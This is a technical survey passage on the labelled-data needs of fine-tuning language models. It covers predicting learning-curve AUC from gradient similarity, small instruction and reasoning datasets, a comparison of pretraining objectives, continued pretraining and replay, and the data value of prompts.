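Measuring an AUC directly takes 5,000 labels and seven fine-tuning runs, and extrapolating a fitted loss curve also takes several runs. Je and Raffel wanted to estimate the AUC from a few labels without any fine-tuning.

Their method first runs the untuned model on up to 2,500 unlabelled inputs and records the average probability the model gives to the tokens of its own answers. It then picks 32 inputs at random from the 10% with the lowest averages, where the model is least confident, and a person labels them. For each labelled example, it computes the gradient $g$ of the loss. Full gradients for 32 examples would fill about 512 gigabytes of memory, so the method computes gradients only for small LoRA matrices, which need about 10 gigabytes.

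It then compares the gradients of every pair of examples by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert g_j \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The 32 examples make 496 pairs. The median of their similarities, which the paper calls CoS-Low, is the predictor.

The last step is a linear regression fitted on tasks with known curves. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it gives

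$$\text{AUC} = 0.310 + 0.545 \times \text{CoS-Low}.$$

The average CoS-Low over the 30 tasks was 0.21. That gives an AUC of 0.42, and reaching 80% of the gain would take about 1,370 examples. If CoS-Low were 0.6, the AUC would be 0.64 and reaching 80% would take about 320 examples.

Intuitively, when the gradients agree, an update that helps with one difficult example also helps with the others, but when they conflict, the model needs more examples to find an update that suits them all. Je and Raffel leave a theoretical explanation to later work, but this account fits their finding that the average CoS-Low fell from 0.21 to 0.11 after fine-tuning on 50 examples. That drop would be expected if the model had already learned what the difficult examples had in common.

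The paper tests the method by predicting each task's AUC from a regression fitted to the other 29. CoS-Low's rank correlation with the true AUC was 0.675, and its average error was 0.086. The paper's baseline, which assumes that nothing improves before 5,000 examples, has an error of 0.391 and is easy to beat. Always guessing the average AUC of the other 29 tasks is a stronger baseline, with an error of about 0.13 when calculated from the published AUCs. CoS-Low's error is about a third lower than that, while the paper's other predictors, such as the model's confidence or the length of its gradients, had errors similar to the stronger baseline's (0.124 to 0.133).

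### When the prediction saves money

The practical alternatives to prediction are to label in steps, fine-tuning after each one until the model is good enough, which wastes training runs, or to label all 5,000 examples at once, which wastes labels. The table shows the average waste for each. The predictor also needed one extra training run on average, because it sometimes underestimated the number of examples required.

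| Target | Labelling in steps: extra runs | Labelling 5,000: extra labels | Predictor: extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 3,860 | 219 |
| 80% | 4 | 3,209 | 748 |
| 90% | 5 | 2,602 | 701 |
| 95% | 5 | 1,699 | 1,115 |

The cheapest method depends on the price of a training run relative to a label. For the 70% target, the predictor is cheapest when a run costs as much as 110 to 3,640 labels. For the 95% target, the range shrinks to about 280 to 580 labels. At the argument-mining corpus's price of 11 cents per label, such a run costs $31 to $64, including the developer's time. If runs cost less than that, labelling in steps is cheaper, and if they cost more, it is better to label everything at once. The predictor is therefore most useful when 70% to 90% of the attainable gain is enough.

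### Where the prediction fails

The method assumes that the model will reach the best attainable accuracy within 5,000 examples. According to Je and Raffel, even with 10,000 examples the model stayed below about 75% of human level on MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. Their table of best results shows a smaller gap on MedMCQA, with 79% for the model and 90% for people. Both benchmarks test a wide range of facts, and examples about some facts do little to teach the model others.

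Human accuracy is a doubtful maximum more generally. On half of the 30 tasks, the model's best accuracy fell short of the assumed maximum, which lowers the AUC even if the model learned quickly. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, but the assumed maximum is 90%. If it were 65%, the AUC would be 0.62 instead of 0.38, and MMLU would be one of the faster tasks. A low AUC can mean either that a model needs many labels or that it soon stops improving, at an accuracy below the assumed maximum. In the second case, buying as many labels as the formula suggests would waste money.

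The regression also has trouble with the slowest tasks. It can't predict an AUC below 0.31 unless CoS-Low is negative, and seven of the 30 tasks had AUCs below that.

The regression has to be fitted again for each model, which took 210 fine-tuning runs (30 tasks at seven training-set sizes). The coefficients for Qwen 2.5 14B were close to Llama's, but those for Mistral 7B were not. For example, a CoS-Low of 0.21 corresponds to an AUC of 0.52 for Mistral and 0.42 for Llama. For the same model, the coefficients carry over to new tasks. The error was 0.109 on ten further tasks, including some where the model had to write a free-form answer.

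### A thousand examples for instruction following

Several papers since 2023 have claimed that a strong pretrained model needs far fewer examples than this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Maybe Only 0.5% Data Is Needed*, selected 0.5% of a huge collection of labelled tasks, which was still about 16,000 examples. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on these examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its average accuracy was 56.6%, against 54.1% for a model trained on the full mixture of tasks. With ten times as many examples of the target task, however, it reached 63.0%. The target under the 95% rule would be 59.8%, so 16,000 examples were not enough to saturate this model.

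Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the better-known case in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained decoder with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen or hand-written answers. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers generally preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

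This led to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on instructions mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Two further experiments supported it. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA on 16 times as much data, ChatGPT rated its answers no more helpful. Adding 30 example dialogues to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%. The model probably knew largely how to converse already, since 30 dialogues seem too few to teach it.

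*LIMA* relies on judgements of which answer is better, and these may reward style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on 1,000 *LIMA* examples with training on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples produced much higher accuracy on school mathematics and multi-step questions. Yet on mathematics GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the *LIMA*-trained model's answers, even though many were wrong. A learning curve based on such a judge could level off while accuracy is still rising.

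In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues cast doubt on the need for careful selection. They trained models on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets, and judges based on GPT-4 and PaLM-2 rated these models above ones trained on *LIMA*'s hand-picked set. This may be because long answers make good training material, because the judges are biased towards long answers, or both.

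### A thousand examples for reasoning

Mathematics problems have answers that can be checked, so scoring them doesn't depend on judges. In early 2025 two groups fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on small sets of problems with long written-out reasoning. Both tested their fine-tuned models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, and on MATH500, which has 500 mostly easier ones.

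Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini write out reasoning and an answer for each, and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Fine-tuned on | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0 | 93.0 |
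| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 |

It is fairly safe to conclude that the other 58,000 examples add almost nothing on MATH500, where even 1,000 random examples supplied most of the gain. On AIME, using all the data raised the score from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem. The 95% interval for that effect runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so a large benefit is still possible.

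The selection also saved no labelling. Muennighoff and colleagues used the length of Gemini's reasoning as a sign of difficulty, so they needed that reasoning for the full collection before they could choose. The selection did cut training from 394 GPU-hours to 7. For someone who pays for each label, the result for random examples is a fairer guide, and those did clearly worse on AIME.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a full learning curve. The team ranked 2,125 problems by the quality of the best available reasoning for each, then trained on the top 400, 800 and so on up to 2,000. With 400 examples, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 57.5% on AIME and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. The paper describes an early plateau after 800 examples. By the 95% rule, MATH500 was saturated at 400 examples or fewer, since its best score was 95.8%. But AIME accuracy reached 63.3% with 800 examples,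 about 64% with 1,200 and 69.6% with 2,000. The 95% target for AIME is 66.1%, so its saturation point lies above 1,200 examples. Each larger set included lower-ranked problems, so the saturation point might have been higher if the added examples had been as good as the first ones.

The original model, trained on 817 examples, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. It scored 44.6% on the 2025 exam, according to the project's code repository (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025). The newer problems may have been harder, or Qwen's pretraining data may have included some of the 2024 problems.

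Smaller models can keep improving with many more examples. *Z1* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for programming on reasoning examples, and its benchmark score rose from 50.1 with 64,000 randomly chosen examples to 53.1 with all 107,000. By the 95% rule, the model was just short of saturation at 64,000.

Reinforcement learning can also work with few problems. The model tries each problem repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. *LIMR* (2025) used 1,389 selected mathematics questions and argued that their relevance matters far more than their number. These counts are not comparable with fine-tuning counts, because the model can learn from many attempts at one question.

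### Teaching a skill or eliciting one

If a thousand examples are enough for competition mathematics, the model probably had most of the skill already. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that it saw a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Their data offer some support for this, as their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct. Examples with so many wrong answers are a poor way to teach mathematics, but they can still show a model how to work through a problem at length and check its steps.

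The best evidence comes from changing the pretrained model. Ye and colleagues used the same 800 examples to fine-tune Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture but less high-quality mathematics and code in its pretraining. After fine-tuning, it scored 9.2% on AIME, whereas Qwen2.5 scored 63.3%. Qwen2.5 had scored 16.5% before fine-tuning, so its lead grew from at most 16.5 points to 54. This suggests that Qwen2.5 improves faster with each example or can reach a higher score, rather than that it simply started ahead. However, accuracy on very hard problems can stay near zero while the loss is falling. The two models may also have had different instruction tuning.

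Model size has a similar effect. After fine-tuning on the 800 examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.5% on AIME, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored 68.3%. So 800 examples are enough only if the model is large and well pretrained.

If fine-tuning only elicits an ability the model already has, a good prompt should sometimes work as well. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* found that carefully written prompts containing a few examples greatly narrow the gap in general helpfulness between a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one, without changing any weights. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what instruction tuning changes is style, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial. Results from larger training sets are consistent with that view. Muennighoff and colleagues report that a model of the same size, trained by DeepSeek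 on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME, well above their own model's score. That model had a different teacher as well as more data, and they leave open whether 1,000 examples could achieve as much.

Je and Raffel's logic tasks are harder to explain as elicitation. In one, the model had to judge whether an argument was valid. Its accuracy rose from 48%, no better than guessing, to 99%, but with an AUC of only 0.245, it needed roughly 900 examples to get halfway. Learning a new answer format would not take that many. The model may have been able to solve such problems by writing out its reasoning, and the labels may have taught it to answer without doing so. Even then, learning this took far more labels than learning the answer format.

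## How self-supervised objectives compare when labels are few

Published models are a poor guide to how the pretraining objective affects the number of labels needed, because they usually differ in other ways too. RoBERTa, for example, was pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT. A fair test changes the objective but keeps the text, model size and training length the same.

### Masked and causal language modelling on the same text

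Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They pretrained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion weights on English web text, using the same text order for every model. The main runs used 100 billion tokens. They trained some models with masked language modelling (MLM), some with causal language modelling (CLM), and some with CLM followed by MLM. They then did over 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs on 12 datasets, trying six learning rates and five seeds for each model and dataset.

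The table gives average scores for models trained with a single objective. The MLM models were trained with 40% of tokens hidden, compared with 15% for BERT.

| Type of task | MLM, 610 million weights | CLM, 610 million | MLM, 1 billion | CLM, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts or pairs of texts | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
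| Finding answers in a passage | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Ranking search results | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

MLM had the better average on three of the four task types, but the gap between the objectives varied widely across individual tasks. With 1 billion weights, the two models were 0.4 points apart on film-review sentiment and 12.5 points apart on MNLI, where the model has to relate two sentences. The gap in question answering comes partly from one dataset on which the CLM model scored 4.9 and the MLM model scored 56.0.

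During fine-tuning, every model could use the words on both sides of each position. The CLM models had never done this in pretraining, so they had to learn it from the labelled examples. On MNLI, they were still behind after training on 32,000 examples. The gap could be wider with only a few hundred, because the models would have less opportunity to learn, but the experiment did not test this.

CLM did better early in pretraining. These are the average classification scores of the models with 610 million weights, fine-tuned from successive stages of pretraining:

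| Pretraining steps | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 68.2 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| CLM | 73.6 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 83.5 |

Causal language modelling (CLM) probably leads early in pretraining because it gets more predictions out of the same text. The study calls this early lead "data efficiency", meaning efficient use of pretraining text, not labels. The lead is useful for languages with little text, since 5,000 pretraining steps use about 12 billion tokens.

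The scores of CLM models also varied less with the fine-tuning learning rate, which may matter more to someone with few labels. Choosing a learning rate takes labelled validation examples, so a model that works at most learning rates could require fewer.

### Switching from one objective to the other

Pretraining with causal language modelling (CLM) first and masked language modelling (MLM) afterwards gave better results than MLM alone. When the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps used CLM, the average score rose from 87.0 to 87.9 in classification and from 62.8 to 67.8 in question answering. Some of this gain depends on the masking rate. An MLM-only model trained with 20% of tokens masked reached 87.6 in classification and 65.0 in question answering, although it did worse at search.

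The order also mattered when training continued from finished models. After 22,000 further steps of MLM, a model first trained with CLM scored 88.4 on classification, compared with 87.5 for one trained only with MLM.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Seq vs Seq*. They built Ettin, pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion weights. The models in each pair shared an architecture and training text, up to 2 trillion tokens, and differed only in their objective and in which positions attention could reach. On MNLI, the 150-million-weight encoder scored 89.2 and the 400-million-weight decoder scored 88.2. Training the finished decoders for another 50 billion tokens to predict hidden words barely changed their MNLI scores. It helped more in search, where the adapted 400-million-weight decoder scored 41.4 and the encoder scored 42.2.

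Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's use of 100 billion pretraining tokens, at which point CLM still benefits from its fast start. The length of the second stage relative to the first may also matter. Both studies used about 50 billion tokens for the second stage, which was 50% of the original pretraining for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues but only 2.5% for Ettin. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues shortened the second stage to 5% of the first, their adapted CLM model also remained behind in classification, with 85.4 against 87.1. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because MLM can turn a decoder into a good encoder if the second stage is long, but not if it is brief.

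Neither paper compares its models at several label counts. Both teams have released their models, so researchers could produce the missing learning curves by fine-tuning alone.

### Detecting replaced words

Such curves do exist for ELECTRA, an encoder from 2020 with a different objective. ELECTRA's pretraining uses two networks. A small generator, trained by MLM, fills in hidden words with its own guesses. A larger network, the discriminator, then judges for every token whether it is original or replaced. If $D_i$ is the probability it gives to token $i$ being original, its loss is

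$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i\ \text{original}} \log D_i \;-\; \sum_{i\ \text{replaced}} \log (1 - D_i).$$

If the generator turns "Nuclear power cuts carbon emissions" into "Nuclear power raises carbon emissions", the discriminator should give "raises" a low probability of being original and the other four words high ones. All five words contribute to the loss, whereas in masked language modelling only the hidden word would. Developers discard the generator after pretraining and fine-tune the discriminator.

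In *Prompting ELECTRA*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared the smaller versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on nine classification tasks. They fine-tuned each model in two ways, with a classification head and with a prompt. To classify a film review with a prompt, they appended "It was great" or "It was terrible" and trained ELECTRA to mark the correct word as original rather than replaced. BERT and RoBERTa instead filled in a blank where that word would go. The table shows accuracy averaged over the nine tasks.

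| Fine-tuning | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head, 16 examples per class | 59.0 | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| Prompt, 16 examples per class | 61.7 | 68.7 | 71.9 |
| Classification head, all training data | 82.2 | 84.4 | 85.5 |

The comparison with BERT is more informative because these versions of BERT and ELECTRA were pretrained on the same text for the same number of steps. With a classification head, ELECTRA led BERT by 3.1 points at 16 examples per class and by 3.3 points with all the data. This steady lead suggests that ELECTRA is more accurate in general, rather than especially good when labels are few. ELECTRA had a much larger lead with few labels, 10.2 points, only when fine-tuning used a prompt. Its pretraining objective therefore helped most when fine-tuning reused the pretraining task.

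ELECTRA generally outperformed RoBERTa when examples were few, but on most tasks the gap closed at around 256 examples per class. ELECTRA stayed ahead at every training-set size on BoolQ and on RTE, the small inference task, but did worse than RoBERTa on news topics with a classification head. *ELECTRA is a Zero-Shot Learner, Too* (2022) also found that prompted ELECTRA outperformed the two models it was compared with on four datasets with 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples.

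ELECTRA's advantage with a classification head is less certain. *Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) reports a 4.8-point lead over RoBERTa on single-sentence tasks. Xia and colleagues found an average lead of 1.2 points, with ELECTRA doing worse on three of the nine tasks. They used only three runs per setting, and the standard deviation of ELECTRA's scores on one film-review dataset was 7.6 points.

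Xia and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA learns to tell opposites apart. When they hid the word "terrible" in a sentence, RoBERTa often gave "terrible" and "great" similar probabilities, since both words fit the grammar and the topic. ELECTRA's generator probably makes the same mistake, which would give the discriminator many chances to learn that "great" is wrong there. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on RoBERTa's predictions, not the generator's.

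Learning curves also exist for pretraining on web pages with their markup and for ERNIE 2.0, both of which come up later.

### Frozen encoders with one to ten examples per class

Chen, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2022) tested more encoders with even fewer labels in *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Encoders for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*. The task was again to label names by type. In each of 600 trials per setting, they drew five classes at random and 1, 5 or 10 labelled words per class, each in its sentence.

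Each encoder turned the labelled words into vectors with its weights frozen rather than fine-tuned. A logistic regression, which works like a classification head trained on its own, then learned to separate the classes from those vectors.

Three of the encoders differ notably from BERT. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it has about a tenth as many as BERT. SpanBERT hides runs of neighbouring words instead of scattered ones. XLNet predicts words in varying orders. The table shows F1 scores averaged over eight sets of English labels.

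| Encoder | 1 example per class | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 38.5 | 63.8 | 68.3 |
| RoBERTa | 31.7 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| BERT | 31.7 | 62.0 | 68.6 |
| XLNet | 28.2 | 54.3 | 61.3 |
| SpanBERT | 25.2 | 49.9 | 56.6 |

With one example per class, ALBERT was best on all eight label sets. With ten examples per class, it was best on only one, and RoBERTa was best on six. SpanBERT came last on average at every training set size, even though its objective was designed around phrases and many names are phrases.

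The encoders also differ in size and pretraining text, so the objectives alone do not explain these differences. The German results suggest that text quality matters. With ten examples per class from a German news dataset, a BERT trained largely on Wikipedia, legal texts and news scored 71.4, while GottBERT, trained on 145 gigabytes of unfiltered web text, scored 64.8.

Because the weights were frozen, the results are also limited evidence about fine-tuning. Logistic regression can separate two classes only if a weighted sum of the numbers in the vectors already distinguishes them. Fine-tuning can rearrange the vectors, so an encoder that does badly with frozen weights may still hold the right information and do well when fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues suspect that SpanBERT's vectors are just harder for a linear classifier to separate.

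The classifier trained on the model's output also affects the score. On CoNLL-2003, a set of news articles, ALBERT with one example per class scored 33.0 using logistic regression and 40.8 when each new word was given the class of the most similar labelled word. That 7.8-point difference is larger than ALBERT's average lead over BERT. With ten examples per class, logistic regression scored higher, at 72.8 to 67.8.

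### Encoders first tuned on another task

Chen and colleagues also tested versions of BERT that had already been fine-tuned on a different labelled task, again with frozen weights. One had learned part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Another had learned MNLI, and a third had learned to find answers in a passage. These are averages over the same eight label sets, with a BERT that ignores capital letters:

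| First tuned on | 1 example per class | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.8 | 60.2 | 65.9 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 40.1 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 30.5 | 59.4 | 64.6 |
| Question answering | 37.9 | 62.8 | 66.3 |

With one example per class, tagging raised BERT's score from 22.0 to 43.0 on CoNLL-2003, which has four types of name. But with ten examples per class, it lowered the score from 80.9 to 68.0 on OntoNotes, which has 18 types, including dates and sums of money.

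Tagging teaches a model to pick out proper nouns, which is a large part of finding names. But it doesn't require the model to tell a person from a company, and training for it probably weakened that distinction in the vectors. Results on the most finely divided dataset, with 66 types, support this: the tagging version was behind even with one example per class (44.0 against 49.7). In the fitted curves, tagging gave BERT a head start but a lower ceiling. Full fine-tuning might restore some of the model's ability to distinguish between types of names.

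Training first on question answering was safer. Chen and colleagues point out that about 40% of the answers in the question-answering data are names or other common types of entity. Training first on inference between sentences, which has little to do with names, made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning first on a closely related task helped far more. After fine-tuning on CoNLL-2003, BERT scored 68.8 with one example per class on WikiGold, a set of Wikipedia texts with the same four entity types, compared with 18.4 for the original BERT. With ten examples per class on OntoNotes, where most types were new, it scored 77.8, slightly below the original's 80.9. Training on a related task can replace many labels when the classes match, but it can lower scores when they differ.

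### More pretraining on text from the task

Developers with few labelled examples often have plenty of unlabelled text from the same source. They can continue pretraining the model on that text with the original objective, so that it learns more about the kind of text it will be fine-tuned on.

Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, trained the smaller BERT for another 100,000 steps on the 25,000 training reviews in IMDb, a collection of film reviews. They ignored the labels and used both of BERT's original objectives, masked language modelling (MLM) and judging whether one sentence follows another. Then they fine-tuned the model to classify the reviews as positive or negative.

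| Labelled reviews | Error without extra pretraining (%) | Error with extra pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.26 | 9.23 |
| 25,000 | 5.40 | 4.37 |

The extra pretraining removed nearly half of the errors with 100 labels and about a fifth with all the labels. Howard and Ruder had already found the same pattern on film reviews with an older network.

The effect of extra pretraining depended on the source of the text. With all the labels, extra pretraining on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses lowered the IMDb error only from 5.40% to 5.24%, and pretraining on news articles raised it to 5.97%. Sun and colleagues also found that extra pretraining raised the error on TREC, the question-type task, from 2.8% to 3.2%, but that is only two more mistakes on a test set of 500 questions.

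Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, extended continued pretraining to eight classification tasks in four fields: biomedicine, computer science, news and reviews. Continued pretraining on text from the field improved results with both small and large training sets, and further pretraining on the task's own unlabelled text improved them again.

The main alternative use of unlabelled text is self-training, in which a model trained on the few labelled examples predicts labels for the unlabelled ones and a new model trains on both. The cycle can then repeat (*Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, 2023). *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared self-training with continued pretraining on five datasets. Continued pretraining gave steadier gains and often beat recent self-training methods, though self-training could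 help more on IMDb with a few hundred labels.

In that comparison, continued pretraining improved F1 on IMDb by 3.6% with 20 labels and by 2.2% with 100. These gains are much smaller than the eight points that Sun and colleagues found with 100 labels. A stronger starting model would explain the difference, because it would make fewer errors for the extra text to correct. The gain did not always grow as labels became scarcer, so the smallest training sets will not necessarily benefit most.

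### Replaying general text during fine-tuning

Developers sometimes mix general text into fine-tuning data to stop a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (March 2026), Kotha and Liang reported that this can also improve the model's performance on the new task, which is surprising because the general text makes the training data less like that task.

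Kotha and Liang ran controlled experiments on models with 150 million weights, pretrained on general web text. They then trained the models on 4 million tokens of target data, which was mathematics, computer code or written instructions with answers. In the replay runs, they moved part of each model's general text from pretraining into this second stage, keeping the total amount of training the same. They measured the loss on new target text and used a fitted power law to work out how much more target data ordinary fine-tuning would have needed to reach the same loss.

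Without replay, reaching the same loss took 1.87 times as many tokens for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. (One figure caption in the paper gives the 1.87 for mathematics instead.) For instructions, 4 million tokens with replay were thus equivalent to about 7.5 million without it. These ratios compare tokens at equal loss and may not hold for labelled examples at equal accuracy. The instruction data are the closest to labelled examples, since they pair tasks with answers.

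Kotha and Liang also tested replay on larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, using a fixed set of human demonstrations. Without replay, the model chose the right action 32.9% of the time. Replaying general instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%. Replay improved a related model's answers to questions in Basque by 2%.

Replay requires more computation, because a run in which half the steps are replay takes twice as many steps to get through the same target data. It is also less useful when pretraining already included plenty of data similar to the target data. When the small models' pretraining had included three-quarters of the code data, replaying general text no longer helped. Kotha and Liang suspect that replay works partly by stabilizing the first few updates and partly by reducing overfitting to a small dataset.

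Changing the training schedule saved much more data than replay did. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a finished model, after the learning rate has fallen to near zero, and raises the rate again. When Kotha and Liang introduced the target data before the learning rate had fallen, and kept the optimiser's running averages, the models needed only a third to a tenth as much target data to reach the same loss. Few people who fine-tune a model can do this, because developers usually release only the finished weights.

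## What a prompt is worth in labelled examples

When labels were few, ELECTRA outperformed BERT by much more with a prompt than with a classification head. A new classification head replaces the output layer that was trained to predict words, discarding what that layer learned in pretraining. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the layer and rewords the task so that the model can answer by predicting a word.

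### One question, two routes

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) takes an example from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The passage lists countries that allow marriage to a dead person, and the question is "can u marry a dead person in france?" The correct answer is yes.

A classification head for this task adds 2,048 random weights to RoBERTa-large, so both answers start with a probability of about 0.5 and the loss starts at about 0.69. Nothing in the input shows which output means "true" and which means "false", so the model has to learn that from the labels.

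A prompt has two parts, a pattern and a verbaliser. The pattern turns the input into a text with a blank. Here it puts "Based on the previous passage," before the question and a blank after it. The verbaliser assigns a word to each label: "Yes" for true and "No" for false. The pretrained output layer already has a vector $w$ for every word in the vocabulary, and the model compares these with its own vector at the blank:

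$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{\exp(w_{\text{Yes}} \cdot h_{\text{blank}})}{\exp(w_{\text{Yes}} \cdot h_{\text{blank}}) + \exp(w_{\text{No}} \cdot h_{\text{blank}})}.$$

Suppose the pretrained model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12, "No" 0.04 and all other words together 0.84. If we count only the two label words, the answer "true" has a probability of 0.75, and the loss is 0.29 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights, but none starts from a random value.

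Real models don't always start ahead in this way. Gao and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large with a prompt and no fine-tuning classified 83.6% of film reviews correctly. On the small inference task RTE, it scored 51.3%, slightly below the 52.7% from always choosing the most common label.

### The average data advantage

Le Scao and Rush wanted to express the benefit of a prompt as a number of labelled examples. Let $n_{\text{head}}(s)$ and $n_{\text{prompt}}(s)$ be the numbers of examples that the two methods need to reach a score $s$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the lowest and highest scores that both learning curves reach. The average data advantage is the area between the curves within that band, divided by the band's height:

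$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \left[\, n_{\text{head}}(s) - n_{\text{prompt}}(s) \,\right] ds.$$

Unlike the data advantage used so far, which is a ratio, this is a difference, counted in examples.

The invented models A and B from earlier show how this measure behaves. B needs a quarter as many examples as A, which saves 300 examples at 80% accuracy and 19,200 at 85.5%. The average saving over the band is about 2,180. Half of the area between the curves comes from the last half-point of accuracy, where A's curve is almost flat. If A's curve had stopped at 6,400 examples, the band would have ended at 85% and the average would have been 1,200. The measure therefore depends heavily on where the curves end, and it is a poor guide to the benefit for someone with 100 labels.

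### Results for RoBERTa-large

Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on eight tasks, with training sets from 10 examples up to the full dataset. They ran each experiment four times, for a total of 1,892 runs. They used the low learning rate and long training that Mosbach and colleagues had recommended. This avoided the short training that spoiled many older results with classification heads.

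At each size they plotted the best score achieved with that many examples or fewer. They also repeated the calculation with the mean of the four runs. The last column comes from a control experiment, described below, in which random first names replaced the label words.

| Task | Prompt over head, best scores | Prompt over head, mean scores | First names over head, best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
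| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 3,506 | 4,526 | 3,355 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 752 | 1,139 | 453 |
| Judging answers about a passage (MultiRC) | 384 | 399 | 309 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 288 | 292 | not tested |
| Sentence inference (RTE) | 282 | 72 | −122 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 281 | −490 | not tested |
| Sentence inference (CB) | 90 | 81 | 12 |
| Same sense of a word in two sentences (WiC) | −424 | 447 | −70 |

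When the curves use the best score across runs, the prompt was worth hundreds of examples on most tasks and did harm only on WiC. When they use the mean, the prompt helps on WiC but hurts on WSC, and its advantage on RTE falls by three-quarters. Le Scao and Rush explain that a few runs did very badly, which lowers the mean but not the maximum. The mean is more useful to someone who trains a model only once. The results for MNLI, BoolQ and CB are the most dependable because they are large compared with their uncertainty whichever way the scores are combined.

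The prompt's advantage of 3,506 examples on MNLI is less than 1% of the dataset's 392,702 training examples. On CB, its advantage of 90 examples is nearly half of the 200 left for training after Le Scao and Rush set aside 50 of the original 250 for development.

The MNLI figure, that a prompt is worth 3,500 examples on average, also seems to conflict with the earlier finding on a very similar task, where Gao and colleagues' two curves met and the prompt's benefit disappeared at around 256 examples per class, or 768 in all. The flat end of the curve probably explains much of the difference, since a gap too small to see there can still be worth thousands of examples.

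### Pattern or label words?

A prompt might help because the model has already learned what its label words mean. Le Scao and Rush tested this by replacing words such as "Yes" and "No" with random first names, so the model had to learn from the labelled examples which name stood for which answer.

With names as answer words, the prompt kept 96% of its advantage over the head on MNLI, 60% on BoolQ and only 13% on CB. On RTE, it did worse than the head. Meaningful words mattered most on small datasets. With more data, the model could learn the meaning of arbitrary words and still benefit from the rest of the prompt. Le Scao and Rush attribute the remaining advantage to the pattern. But the version with names also kept the pretrained output layer and predicted its answer at a blank, as in pretraining, so the pattern's wording may not explain all of that advantage.

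Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with 16 examples per class. On film reviews, fine-tuning with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative reached 92.7% accuracy. Using the unrelated words "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy to 91.5%, and swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered it to 83.2%. A classification head scored 81.4%. On the harder task of sentence inference, shuffling "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" among the labels lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 60.6%, still well above the 48.4% reached with a classification head.

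The wording and layout of the pattern mattered too. Moving the blank from between the two sentences to the end lowered accuracy on the same inference task to 65.8%. But Le Scao and Rush found that the choice of pattern usually made less difference than the random seed, possibly because they compared only sensible patterns written by people experienced with the method.

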